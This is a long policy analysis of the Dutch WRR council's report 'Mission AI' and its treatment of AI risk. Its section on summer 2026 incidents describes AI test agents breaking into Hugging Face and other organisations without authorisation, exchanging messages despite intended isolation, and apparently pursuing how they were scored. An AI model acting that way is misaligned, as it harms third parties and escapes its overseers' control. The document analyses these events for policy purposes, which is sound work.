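The council writes that a missile can kill a person without wishing anyone harm, and that AI can likewise be dangerous because it is very good at achieving goals that people chose badly. This is the problem of *value alignment*, or making a machine's goals match our own. Russell compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food and his family that way. The council also retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which a very intelligent machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine might begin by wiping out humanity so that it can turn all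 the matter it finds into paperclips without interference. The council concludes that single-minded AI without goals of its own is a greater danger than AI with wicked plans.

The council rejected the idea that AI would cause human extinction through hatred or ambition, but in the same passage it called another route to extinction more realistic. Its example was the paperclip story by Bostrom, whose scenarios it had just described as speculative. Everybody dies in that story, although the machine has no malice. The "myth" the council refuted is therefore the version found in films, not the one that worries researchers like Bostrom.

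The example also shows a gap in Pinker's argument. He is right that intelligence does not bring its own goals, but Bostrom's machine has a reason to get rid of people because they might interfere with the goal they gave it. A system could seek control as a means to almost any end, without testosterone or a fear of death. The council's chapter does not answer this objection, because it explains neither why a capable system would not reason this way nor how people could stop it if it did.

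The council raises the objection that AGI is still far off only against the fear of a malicious machine. If that is a reason not to worry about malice, it is equally a reason not to worry about a superintelligent machine that makes paperclips.

The council then moves from the paperclips to a present-day example. According to Russell, recommendation programs on social media had the goal of getting people to click, and they achieved it partly by changing users' tastes, because people with extreme political opinions are easier to predict. The council reports this as fact on the basis of Russell's book. The example illustrates a badly chosen goal well, but the harm is far smaller than human extinction, and the company can change the program whenever it likes. The whole range of catastrophic risk lies between a poisoned political debate and the end of humanity, and the council does not say how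 far along that range misdirected AI might go.

### What reached the ministers

The summary, which a minister is more likely to read than the chapter on myths, is blunter than that chapter. In chapter 4, the myth is that AI will *soon* equal human beings. In the summary and the concluding chapter, Prins and colleagues leave out "soon" and list, among the extreme images of AI, the idea that it could equal and even surpass all human abilities and could turn against humanity. Neither passage mentions badly chosen goals. Someone who read only the summary would wrongly conclude that the council considered the whole subject a fantasy.

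The summary does explain why such images matter. Expectations that are too high lead to disappointment and careless uses of AI. Exaggerated fears lead to aversion, so that society misses the opportunities the technology offers, and the council expects the damage to show mainly in the longer term. It therefore advises the government to be critical of parties that have high expectations of AI or that sketch risky scenarios. The concluding chapter repeats the advice, but there the government should be critical of those who sketch *only* the risky scenarios. This is a much better rule, because an official who followed the summary's version would distrust anyone who described a serious danger, not just people who never talked about anything else.

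Being critical also requires a way to tell good scenarios from bad ones. The chapter has a checklist for officials who want to use an AI system, with eighteen questions on matters such as data quality, the definition of fairness and whether anyone can explain the outcome. It has no such list for judging claims about future danger. Useful questions would have been what a system must be able to do for the scenario to happen, who could measure that ability, and whether people could still switch the system off.

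By 2023 the WRR had shortened its message further. In an English animation about the five tasks, it wants to demystify AI by "puncturing unrealistic doomsday scenarios" and overly high expectations. The phrase could mean that some doomsday scenarios are unrealistic or that all of them are. The same words accompany *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology*, the WRR's January 2023 notice announcing the English book. The book's chapter on demystification opens as it did in 2021, with the same pairing of utopia and doom and the same three groups of myths. Its main example of language software is still the GPT-3 essay, although ChatGPT had come out several weeks earlier.

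### Impossible, far off or a distraction

Someone who calls superhuman AI a myth may mean that it is impossible, that it is far off, or that talking about it distracts from more urgent matters. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, an asteroid due in a hundred years would be far off but not impossible, and whether discussing it would keep a government from repairing its dikes is a separate question.

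The council does not claim that superhuman AI is impossible. It says outright that nobody should rule out in advance that machines will equal people, and it rejects Ng's comparison with Mars. *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), describes less cautious critics, who consider even the assumption that AI could escape human control scientifically unfounded. No one has proved that it couldn't, though, and the council was right not to claim otherwise.

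It does claim that such AI is far off, but events since 2021 have weakened that claim considerably. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released by the American company Anthropic in late 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and it considers its tasks unreliable beyond sixteen hours.

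These are mostly software tasks, and they are neater than most real work. But the council's own list of features that make a problem hard for AI, borrowed from Russell, includes how long a system has to pursue a goal, and machines have advanced quickly in that respect.

*ARC-AGI-3*, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to what Marcus and Davis had in mind, because it places a model in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about half a per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the task. The gap between those two scores supports the council's warning about demonstrations, because it shows how much the result depends on the test's setup. Even the lower score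 is far above any model's score in the spring. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Other evidence supports the council's position. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI had to outperform all but the best professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

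"Far out of reach with current methods" was a defensible reading of the research in 2021, but it was too confident as a forecast. Although AGI in that demanding sense does not yet exist, programs still based on deep learning now do many things that the council thought would require fundamental breakthroughs. The council could reply that the training methods developed since then are those breakthroughs, but then they arrived within a few years. A development that experts place in 2050, 24 years from now, also falls well within the period the council is supposed to study. Parliament set it up to warn the government about the longer term, and the council itself expected AI to take decades to spread through society.

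### The incidents of summer 2026

The council's other reason for calm was that AI has no motive to act against people's wishes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke without permission into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. METR investigated the case and reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep some 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but that they had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

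At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed other cases, in which three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The tests dated back to April.

According to METR, the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. They pursued a goal that came from their task in a way their makers had not authorised, without any ill will towards Hugging Face or anyone else. The council had described almost exactly this danger in its pages on King Midas, and it was right that malice is the wrong thing to look for. But its example was a program that selects posts on social media, and it discussed a machine removing obstacles only in a thought experiment about the distant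 future. In 2026, systems well short of superintelligence were already getting round barriers that people had put in their way.

The incidents do not show that AI will destroy humanity. The agents had been working on hacking tasks, so their hacking is less surprising, and their developers could act against them once they knew what was happening. In the terms used here, this was a brief and limited loss of control. The delay is perhaps most worrying, because people can only stop a system if they notice what it is doing, and the victim noticed before the developer did.

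### Does talk of extinction distort policy?

The claim about distraction does not depend on any forecast, because talk about superhuman AI might crowd out attention to people whom AI harms today even if such AI were near. Prins and colleagues support the claim with one example. Philosophers and journalists had spent much time on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, while simpler driver-assistance systems already on the market were harming people. The example is apt, but it shows only that people discussed one question a great deal and another too little, not that they would have turned to the neglected question if the other had never come up.

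In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals for papers on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and articles that were not mainly about the subject, they read 81 papers. They found bold claims with little support, such as speculative calculations of tipping points. Many papers pictured AI as a rival to humans or defined the danger in terms of consciousness, and one expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered who owns the infrastructure, how much power the big technology companies have, or what politics could do. They argue that this way of thinking hinders regulation of the damage AI already does, and that policymakers should look less at the worst conceivable outcome and more at how AI is built into society now.

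They also point to signs of political influence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed that statement in the European Parliament that September. In California, a bill that the Center co-drafted would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

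Their criticism of the literature is persuasive, and it resembles the council's own complaint that people project human traits onto machines. It is less clear that the talk damaged policy, because a review of journal articles can't show what legislators would have done otherwise. The California bill failed when the governor vetoed it. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, although they acknowledge that most of the debate takes place elsewhere. Their search was too early to include anything on the incidents of 2026.

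Dutch experience before 2021 hardly supports the fear that discussing the larger danger distracts from smaller ones. In 2018, Socialist senators raised the larger danger, and the minister's reply dealt with smaller ones. A speaker then raised it at the WRR's opening meeting, and the recorded discussion did the same.

The council's related claim, that exaggerated fear causes aversion, has some support in history, such as the European rejection of genetically modified crops. It has not held for AI so far. The most prominent warnings of extinction came in 2023, during the excitement over ChatGPT, and did not stop people from using it. The claim also doesn't help determine whether a particular fear is exaggerated, since fear of a real danger causes aversion too, sometimes rightly.

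People who think the WRR dismissed the risk too lightly can point to Hinton and Bengio, whom it quoted on the limits of deep learning and who both signed public warnings in 2023. They can also use the council's own reasoning. It expected society to learn to regulate AI as it had learned to regulate cars, by gaining experience and tightening the rules after accidents. That approach works only if society survives the accidents. If there is even a modest chance of an accident that nobody survives, precautions have to be taken beforehand, while the evidence is still incomplete and the scenarios are still speculative.

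Those who consider such scenarios harmful reasonably reply that a small chance of an infinite loss can justify almost anything. Bareis and colleagues note that risk analysts normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and that nobody has a reliable probability for extinction by AI. A government that accepted every such argument could indefinitely postpone help for the victims of a biased fraud-detection system, because there would always be something worse to prevent.

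Some measures avoid the dilemma. Independent inspection of the companies' tests would have been useful in the summer of 2026 whether one sees those incidents as early signs of a catastrophe or as ordinary negligence by powerful firms. The disagreement is sharper over measures that address only one of the two concerns. Specialists who examine new models for dangerous abilities are scarce and expensive, and their work does not help a family that an algorithm has wrongly marked as fraudulent.

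## The dangers the WRR took seriously

Most of the harms in *Mission AI* come from systems that schools, benefit offices, warehouses and armies were already using in 2021. The council describes them mainly in its chapters on engagement and regulation, and in a section on national security that fills more than twenty pages of the Dutch edition. In 2019 it had also published a report on what happens when digital systems fail on a large scale, which comes closer to catastrophic risk.

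### Discrimination that looks objective

In 2020 British pupils could not sit their final exams because of the lockdowns, and the authorities used an algorithm to set their grades. It combined the grade expected for each pupil, the pupil's ranking among classmates and the school's results in recent years. Officials did not simply accept the teachers' estimates because teachers often overestimate their own pupils. In more than 35 per cent of cases the algorithm gave a lower grade than the teacher had. It marked down pupils at state schools far more than pupils at private ones, because state schools had done worse in the past. Earlier results therefore lowered the grades of strong pupils at improving state schools.

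Prins and colleagues use this case to show how an algorithm meant to be fairer can prolong inequality. Gaps in the data can have a similar effect. Many AI applications work badly for women, for example, because the data behind them mostly describe men.

The council considers this kind of discrimination harder to fight than the older kind, because it looks objective and there is no racist boss or banker to report. Companies may present unequal treatment as a favour. Some insurers offer a discount to customers who hand over personal data, but rarely explain how they use the data to set prices. Many interest groups do not yet understand how AI affects the people they represent.

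The main Dutch example is SyRI, which linked seventeen types of data from sources such as the tax authorities and municipalities to estimate how likely a person was to be committing benefits fraud. According to the government, officials had to investigate any irregularity before taking a decision with legal consequences. The organisations and citizens who challenged SyRI in court argued that the authorities used it mainly in areas already known as problem neighbourhoods. The court found that SyRI's risk profiles could lead to biased connections, for instance with poverty or a migrant background, and that the invasion of privacy was out of proportion to the importance of detecting fraud. The government then stopped using the system.

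The evidence in these cases varies in strength. The British case includes figures, but the court in the SyRI case referred to possible rather than measured bias. In Roermond, the police used smart cameras at a shopping centre to look for travelling gangs of thieves. The complaint that this discriminated by nationality came from Amnesty International, which wanted the project stopped. The council also cites Gijs van Dijck's research on OxRec, a program the Dutch probation service uses to advise courts on the risk of reoffending. Van Dijck argued that its predictions were regularly wrong and no better than its predecessor's, and that it risked discriminating by race or class. The evidence is thin partly because of the secrecy the council complains about, since outsiders can hardly measure bias in a system they are not allowed to inspect.

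### Surveillance as a business model

Organisations used to decide what they were looking for and then collect the data they needed. With AI, they collect data first, because AI is good at finding patterns nobody expected and almost any data might turn out to be useful. The data are also becoming more intimate, as devices now record faces, voices and emotions, often without people noticing.

Many companies make money this way, so every restriction on surveillance costs them income. They also gain by working together. Through Google Maps, Spotify can see what its users listen to while driving, and Google can add their musical tastes to its profiles. Employees have even less choice than customers. An app used by the Dutch postal company PostNL calculates each delivery worker's route and how long it should take, with little regard for the weather or post left over from the day before. Workers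 who take longer can face disciplinary measures.

Prins and colleagues worry that companies and governments are learning more about citizens, who understand less and less of what happens to their data. They see this growing imbalance as the danger, rather than surveillance in itself. The law offers limited help because it mostly protects individuals, while AI sorts people into groups. For example, a careful driver might pay a higher insurance premium because other people with a similar profile have accidents.

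The council had complained that talk of malicious machines distracts from real problems, and it makes a similar complaint here about talk of ethics. It follows the researcher Kate Crawford, who argues that abstract debates about good practice suit the big companies because they leave out questions of power. The council adds that people who discuss how to do something tend to forget to ask whether to do it at all. It therefore doubts that regulating one application at a time is enough, and wants society to debate whether such intensive surveillance is desirable.

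### Dependence on a few companies

A digital service that attracts more users collects more data, which helps the company improve the service and attract still more users. This gives large technology companies a lead that smaller ones struggle to close. The large companies have also bought many promising AI start-ups. The council compares this to the electricity industry shortly before the First World War, when General Electric, Westinghouse, Siemens and AEG were the largest companies in the world and agreed to divide the global export market among themselves.

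Competitors are the first to suffer. In October 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives described a "kill zone" around Apple, Facebook, Google and Amazon that other companies had to avoid to survive. Amazon, for example, developed rival products using data about businesses that relied on its cloud services. The council is at least as worried about democracy, because a handful of companies could shape political debate and public services without a mandate from voters.

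Public bodies are already losing control of their own work. An assessment for two Dutch universities found that Google alone decided how to use the metadata from its education software (the records of how staff and students used it) and could change the terms without asking. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights observed that suppliers often make the design choices in Dutch municipalities' AI systems. A supplier's reading of a national rule then becomes the practice of every municipality that buys its product, although no elected council chose it. Prins and colleagues expect this dependence to grow if the government is slow to build up its own knowledge of AI.

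Most of this evidence concerns office software and cloud storage, and the council assumed that AI would follow the same course, which it largely has. The council mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic here, so newcomers could evidently still break through. But both relied on money and computing power from large established companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### War, propaganda and control

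Autonomous weapons take up much of the council's section on national security, although the council thinks they receive too much attention. By 2017 sixteen countries had armed drones. In 2018 Syrian rebels attacked a Russian airbase with thirteen drones, and somebody tried to assassinate the president of Venezuela with one.

The council sees three obstacles to a ban on autonomous weapons:

- *Countries cannot agree on a definition.* Autonomy depends on which tasks the machine performs, whether a person can intervene, and how complex its decisions are. A landmine explodes without anyone's command, but few people would call it autonomous.
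- *The technology also has peaceful uses.* A drone that recognises a customer and delivers a parcel uses almost the same software as one that recognises a person and shoots.
- *No military power supports a complete ban.* The countries in favour mainly fear what stronger ones could do to them.

Bostrom and LeCun, who take opposite sides in the debate about superintelligence, both told an interviewer that the greater precision of such weapons could reduce the number of deaths. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale replies that politicians would then feel less pressure to end a war, which could continue at a low level for years.

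AI also helps armies analyse information and make decisions faster, but an enemy can exploit this. Researchers have made programs mistake buses for ostriches and turtles for guns by changing a few details in pictures. In the same way, an attacker might disguise a hospital as a military facility so that the other side bombs it, or make something harmless look like an attack to provoke a real one. Between nuclear powers, such a deception could be catastrophic. Prins and colleagues do not discuss that possibility. They count faster decisions among the benefits of AI, although speed also leaves people less time to discover a deception.

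Information warfare is aimed at whole populations. The council's main example is the terrorist organisation IS, which used Twitter to spread confusion in the cities it was attacking. People did most of that work, but the platforms' algorithms gave their messages an enormous reach. AI can now do more of the work by building profiles of individuals, finding out which messages appeal to them and producing chatbots that imitate people. The council was right about the direction of the technology. Its examples show how far propaganda can spread, but they don't show how many people it persuades.

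Data that looks harmless can be a weakness too. The running app Strava revealed the location of a secret American base in Africa, and Russian intelligence services analysed Donald Trump's tweets to draw up a psychological profile of him.

The last of these threats is the export of digital authoritarianism, in which governments that use AI to control their own people supply the technology or methods to others. The council's example is China, where, it says, people with a low social credit rating cannot board trains or planes, and human rights organisations call the province of Xinjiang an open-air prison. Dissidents and minorities in the importing countries would suffer most directly. Prins and colleagues recommend that countries strengthen their defences against two threats, information warfare and the export of digital authoritarianism.

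### The 2019 report on digital disruption

Prins, Schrijvers and colleagues (2019), in *Voorbereiden op digitale ontwrichting*, studied digital disruption, a serious disturbance of normal life caused by the failure of digital processes. Electricity, payments or public transport might stop or run less efficiently. They imagined a fire breaking out in the digital world and asked which fire brigade the country could call. The WRR's project page, *Digital disruption*, lists the study's questions, including how far digital disruption resembles other disasters and what the country could learn from them.

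Several incidents had already shown the danger. The WannaCry attack forced the British health service to cancel 19,000 appointments. NotPetya halted part of the container traffic through Rotterdam and medicine production at a factory in Oss. (The report dates both attacks to 2016, but they took place in 2017.) Failures can also happen without an attacker. In early summer 2019, a fault put the emergency number 112 out of action for hours, and people also could not reach hospitals, municipalities and companies.

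Such failures spread for several reasons. Organisations worldwide use the same hardware and software, so one flaw can affect all of them at almost the same time. They also depend on long chains of suppliers, many of them abroad, and often do not know who else is in the chain. When a company in the middle fails, customers who have never heard of it may have to stop work. The old paper and analogue alternatives are also disappearing. Because people cannot see digital processes, they may lose trust in a service and stop relying on it if they merely suspect a fault.

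The hackers who broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011 came close to causing a disruption of this sort. DigiNotar issued certificates that prove a website is genuine, and the hackers obtained false ones. Microsoft and other browser makers then threatened to reject all the company's certificates. If they had done so immediately, the government could not have cleared goods through customs or paid certain benefits.

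The council found the country poorly prepared for such an event:

- *Fallback options.* There was no coherent policy on backup systems, on cutting off infected networks or on holding exercises.
- *Information.* Organisations shared knowledge of their own weaknesses, but nobody had a good picture of how they depended on one another.
- *Powers.* The government needed the help of private companies, often foreign ones, and had no clearly defined legal power to step in if they refused. Nor did it have a scale for ranking digital incidents by severity, which would have helped it decide when to act.
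- *Recovery.* Large insurers refused to pay for damage from worldwide cyberattacks, which they classed as armed conflict.

According to the WRR's *Preparations for digital disruption should become stated goal of security policy* (2021), a notice about the English edition, nearly all existing measures were meant to prevent incidents. The council mainly advised the government to make preparation for digital disruption an explicit part of security policy. It wanted the government to publish a regular overview of the systems and companies on which vital services depend, and to give digital emergency services a clearly limited power to intervene. It also proposed research into a Dutch or European insurance pool and better use of data from past incidents.

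### Catastrophic risk under another name?

The 2019 report partly concerns catastrophic risk. Several weeks without electricity or payments would be a catastrophe, and the English edition, WRR's *Preparing for Digital Disruption* (2021), mentions a complete breakdown of the digital infrastructure. When the Dutch report came out, the council warned of "huge damage and real casualties", as quoted in NL Times' *Netherlands not prepared for large scale cyber attacks* (2019). But the incidents described in the report lasted from hours to months, and the societies affected recovered. Recovery is also the last of the four stages in the report's plan, after preparedness, detection and response. The report therefore covers the lower end of catastrophic risk and leaves out existential risk.

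The council's reasoning would also apply to larger dangers. In 2019 Prins and colleagues conceded that there had been too few serious incidents to predict the costs well. They argued that prevention could never make a country completely safe, so the government should arrange its powers and fallback options in advance. Two years later the council, with Prins and Schrijvers again among the authors, treated the uncertainty about superhuman AI mainly as a reason to concentrate on other things. It could defend the difference by pointing out that WannaCry had happened. That justifies spending more on defence against cyberattacks, but some of the same preparations would help with both dangers. A country that can isolate a network and keep its hospitals running without it is better protected against both hackers and an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

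*Mission AI* makes little use of the earlier work. Its section on national security mentions NotPetya, gives the 2019 report one sentence, and adds that sensors in everyday objects create new openings for attacks with AI. In the chapter on regulation, the council calls dependence on foreign cloud companies a risk to the whole chain of AI applications. The council could have combined these points to argue that if thousands of organisations build their services on the same few AI models, a flaw in one model could affect all of them at once, just as a flaw in widely used software does. But it discusses dependence mainly as a matter of privacy, prices and democratic control, and does not work out what would happen if a shared AI system failed.

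The 2019 report also divides incidents into attacks and accidents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits neither category well, because the agents carried out an attack that no person had ordered.

### Large-scale harms inside and outside the advice

The table compares these dangers with two others that people often mention in discussions of catastrophic risk.

| Danger | What it could damage | Timing | Human intent | Place in the WRR's advice |
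|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Individuals and disadvantaged groups | Present in 2021 | Usually none | Long discussion with Dutch cases |
| Surveillance | Most of the population, gradually | Present in 2021 | Deliberate collection, often without intent to harm | Long discussion and a recommendation |
| Power of a few companies | Markets, public services, democracy | Growing over years | Pursuit of profit | Long discussion and a recommendation |
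| Information warfare | Public debate in whole countries | Present in 2021 | Hostile | Discussion and a recommendation |
| Export of digital authoritarianism | People in the importing countries | Present in 2021 | Deliberate control | Part of the same recommendation |
| Military AI | Soldiers and civilians, possibly whole states | Partly in use in 2021 | Deliberate, with room for error and deception | Long discussion |
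| Digital disruption | A sector or a whole country | Present in 2019, lasting hours to months | Attack or accident | Separate report, brief mention in *Mission AI* |
| Biological attack with the help of AI | Possibly millions of lives | Future | Hostile | No recommendation |
| Loss of control over AI | Anything from one company to all of humanity | Brief cases in 2026, larger ones uncertain | None required | Discussion among the myths, no recommendation |

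The council considered harms that can affect entire countries, such as war, propaganda and the failure of vital services. In those cases, a government can usually deter an opponent or engineers can repair a broken system. Neither is certain with the two dangers in the last rows. A small group that wants to release a virus may not care about retaliation, and a system that has escaped control may resist repair. The council omitted both dangers. Omitting loss of control is harder to excuse, because the council had itself described how badly chosen goals could lead to it.

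The council has not filled these gaps in later editions. Prins and colleagues adapted the 2023 English book for foreign readers but did not update it. In March 2026, the WRR's web page on AI still listed *Mission AI* as the council's only report on the subject.

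## The WRR's eleven recommendations and what the government did with them

The WRR made two recommendations for each of its five tasks, and an eleventh for an organisation to keep the programme going. When it presented them to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021, his government had already resigned and was serving as a caretaker. On 8 December the economics minister, Blok, sent the report to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives. He left the reply to the next cabinet because of the report's size, the complexity of the tasks and the number of recommendations. He thought a reply might come before the summer of 2022.

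The government's reply came on 7 October 2022, eleven months after the report. In April the House's committee for digital affairs had asked the new economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, to consider in her reply whether laws and rules could be carried out in practice (Tweede Kamer, *Verzoek inzake de kabinetsreactie op het WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'*, 2022). Senior officials from nearly all ministries discussed a draft on 31 August, and several ministries asked for changes. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'* (2022), a memo for the council of ministers, includes their requests. Adriaansens (2022) sent parliament the memo late, on 18 October, explaining that her ministry had by mistake not drawn up the decision memo that parliament now expected with such letters. The House debated the reply on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release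 of ChatGPT.

### What the cabinet accepted

The cabinet agreed with the WRR that AI is a system technology with a fundamental effect on the economy and society. It stressed that this effect was not only negative, and described its AI policy as a way to increase trust and make the most of opportunities. It also quoted an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add up to 1.4 per cent of GDP a year to economic growth.

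The cabinet answered the recommendations one by one in an eighteen-page annex. The table shows each recommendation, the cabinet's answer and what happened later.

| | What the WRR asked | The cabinet's answer in 2022 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make learning about AI an explicit aim of government | Accepted, with existing courses and small projects | In 2024 many AI systems in use had no demonstrable risk assessment |
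| 2 | Help the public understand AI, starting with algorithm registers | Accepted, with a register that would become compulsory | 1,421 entries in April 2026, no legal duty by September 2025 |
| 3 | Choose a Dutch "AI identity" | Declined to choose fields, and reworded as human-centred AI | An industrial policy "with focus" in October 2025 |
| 4 | Train and certify people who work with AI | Largely deferred to EU rules and standards | A certificate for professionals in preparation in January 2023 |
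| 5 | Strengthen civil-society organisations | Answered with existing projects | Civil-society groups presented their own transparency model in 2024 |
| 6 | Organise feedback between developers, users and the people affected | Accepted, through EU rules and a Dutch guideline | EU duties for high-risk systems postponed until at least December 2027 |
| 7 | Draw up a broad legislative agenda | Reworded as a continuing dialogue | The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 |
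| 8 | Use legislation to steer surveillance, dependence on companies and concentrated power | Accepted, mainly as a task for the EU | Still working on legislation in late 2025 |
| 9 | Develop an "AI diplomacy" | Accepted, with existing partnerships and trade missions | A conference on military AI in the Netherlands in February 2023 |
| 10 | Defend the country against information warfare and the export of digital dictatorship | Partly accepted, without the first step the WRR proposed | A law on screening investments in force since June 2023 |
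| 11 | Set up an AI coordination centre and a ministerial sub-council | Declined, with a committee of officials instead | Separate bodies for ministries and supervisors |

In most of its answers, the cabinet agreed with the WRR and then listed what ministries were already doing. The WRR had noted, for example, that digital-rights groups understood AI much better than organisations for patients, teachers or people in poverty. It wanted the government to help these less informed organisations through subsidies and training. The cabinet replied with online courses for care workers and teachers, and a working group of unions and employers, but did not mention subsidies.

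Van Weerdenburg, an MP for the opposition party PVV, called the reply one big evasive manoeuvre, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the record of the January debate. She read out a list of its stock answers, such as "it is on the agenda" and "Brussels deals with that". She also objected that the €2 million a year the cabinet had linked to demystification was meant for people who could not use a computer. Adriaansens answered that people need to know how a computer works before they can use AI. Van Weerdenburg conceded that the algorithm register and a new supervisor for algorithms counted as real action.

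The minister said in her defence that the WRR's work and the government's own plans had proceeded in parallel, with a new cabinet formed in between, and that people might not have connected them well enough. The dates support her account. The government published its Strategic Action Plan for AI in October 2019, sixteen months after asking the WRR for advice and two years before receiving it. By 2022 it had programmes in almost every area the recommendations covered, and it was easier to fit the recommendations to these programmes than to change the programmes.

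The cabinet was more reluctant where the WRR wanted something new. It saw little sense in deciding broadly in advance how to regulate, since the right instrument depends on the case, and it considered existing law largely fit for algorithms. That is a fair objection to fixing the instruments early. But the WRR also wanted the legislative agenda to set out policy goals, because it feared that if the government waited too long, a few companies would become too powerful to correct.

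The WRR had suggested covering information warfare in the annual national cybersecurity assessment as a quick first step. The cabinet replied that this assessment concentrates on cyber incidents and that another one, on threats from foreign states, covers disinformation where relevant. Ministers did not want to promise what either assessment would contain because officials write both without political direction, which is a better reason than most of the others in the annex.

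The cabinet's answers to two recommendations, on training and feedback, relied partly on the AI Act, which was still a draft. The act would require organisations to put competent people in charge of supervising high-risk AI systems, and require developers and users to inform each other about risks. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties will therefore apply at least five years after the cabinet responded.

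The cabinet also looked to the European Union to address the power of large technology companies. It agreed with the WRR that surveillance will continue as long as companies make money by collecting data, and it expected the most from European laws on digital markets and services. Three years later it gave much the same answer to the Advisory Council on International Affairs. In the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Kamerbrief inzake kabinetsreactie AIV advies op AI* (2025), the cabinet agreed that Europe should prevent "Big Tech" from gathering more power, and wrote that it was working on effective and proportionate legislation.

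### The algorithm register

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use. The WRR did not think such a list would teach people much by itself. According to Prins and colleagues, it becomes useful only if the government also talks with the officials who work with the algorithms and the citizens who have to deal with them. Whether that happens depends on how good the information is, whether people can act on it, and how the responsible organisation reacts when someone finds a problem. The WRR therefore wanted to require the government to evaluate the registers periodically.

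The cabinet accepted the recommendation more fully than any other, partly because the House had already asked for a register. It had done so in a motion by the GreenLeft leader Jesse Klaver, after a scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet promised that the register would include at least the high-risk algorithms and describe such things as their purpose and expected consequences. It also promised that the law would eventually make registration compulsory for government organisations, but first it wanted to test whether they could manage the work.

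The register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), an article on a local government news site. The government has since dated the launch to early 2022, but December fits better with the cabinet's letter of October 2022, which still describes the register as a plan. By mid-February 2024 it had 291 entries. Amsterdam had published 40, Utrecht 38, The Hague 29 and Rotterdam 11. About forty other municipalities had published between one and five, and the great majority had published none.

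Later in 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, asked central government organisations which AI systems they had. They reported 433, of which about 5 per cent were in the register. Of the 120 systems already in use, 54 per cent had no demonstrable risk assessment. This may partly explain the gaps in the register, since an organisation that has never examined an algorithm's consequences will struggle to describe them to the public.

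In December 2024 a group of civil-society organisations reached a similar conclusion about government as a whole. Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) puts the register's coverage after two years at only 2 per cent and calls the promise of a complete register in 2025 unattainable. The groups found that government organisations knew too little about their own algorithms, saw openness as a risk, and looked to one another for leadership. The 2 per cent figure cannot be compared with the Court of Audit's, which covered only AI systems in central government.

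The register has grown considerably since then. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and about 1,000 by September, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) gives 1,306 for December 2025 and 1,421 for April 2026. But the 507 organisations that had joined by April had published fewer than three algorithms each on average. It is also unclear how complete the register is, because nobody has a reliable count of all the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use.

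The ministries' own inventories give a better idea. In 2025 the House passed a motion by the member Six Dijkstra that asked every ministry for a plan. The motion concerned "impactful" algorithms, which officials call category B, in addition to the high-risk AI systems in category A. The results varied:

- *Prime minister's ministry.* It had one algorithm in the register in July 2025, according to the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025).
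- *Tax administration.* The Ministerie van Financiën reported 84 algorithms in category B and none in category A. The tax administration had dealt with 39 of the 84, combining some of them, and had published 35 entries.
- *Benefits agency.* The same ministry expected this agency, which handles the childcare benefits at the centre of the scandal, to finish only in 2026, a year later than the tax administration and customs.
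- *Enterprise agency RVO.* It had identified 38 algorithms and published nine of them, which brought its total to 13, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer.

In another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), one ministry wrote that it planned to have all its impactful algorithms in the register by the end of 2026. The figures for the tax administration show that a legal duty covering only high-risk AI would not have required it to register any algorithms.

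In October 2022 the cabinet wrote that it would make registering algorithms compulsory. Three months later the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, told the House that this could happen in 2024 at the earliest, because the government first had to decide which algorithms to include and align that choice with the AI Act. In January 2025 a House committee asked the government to explore whether a legal duty was advisable at all, and the government reported back that September.

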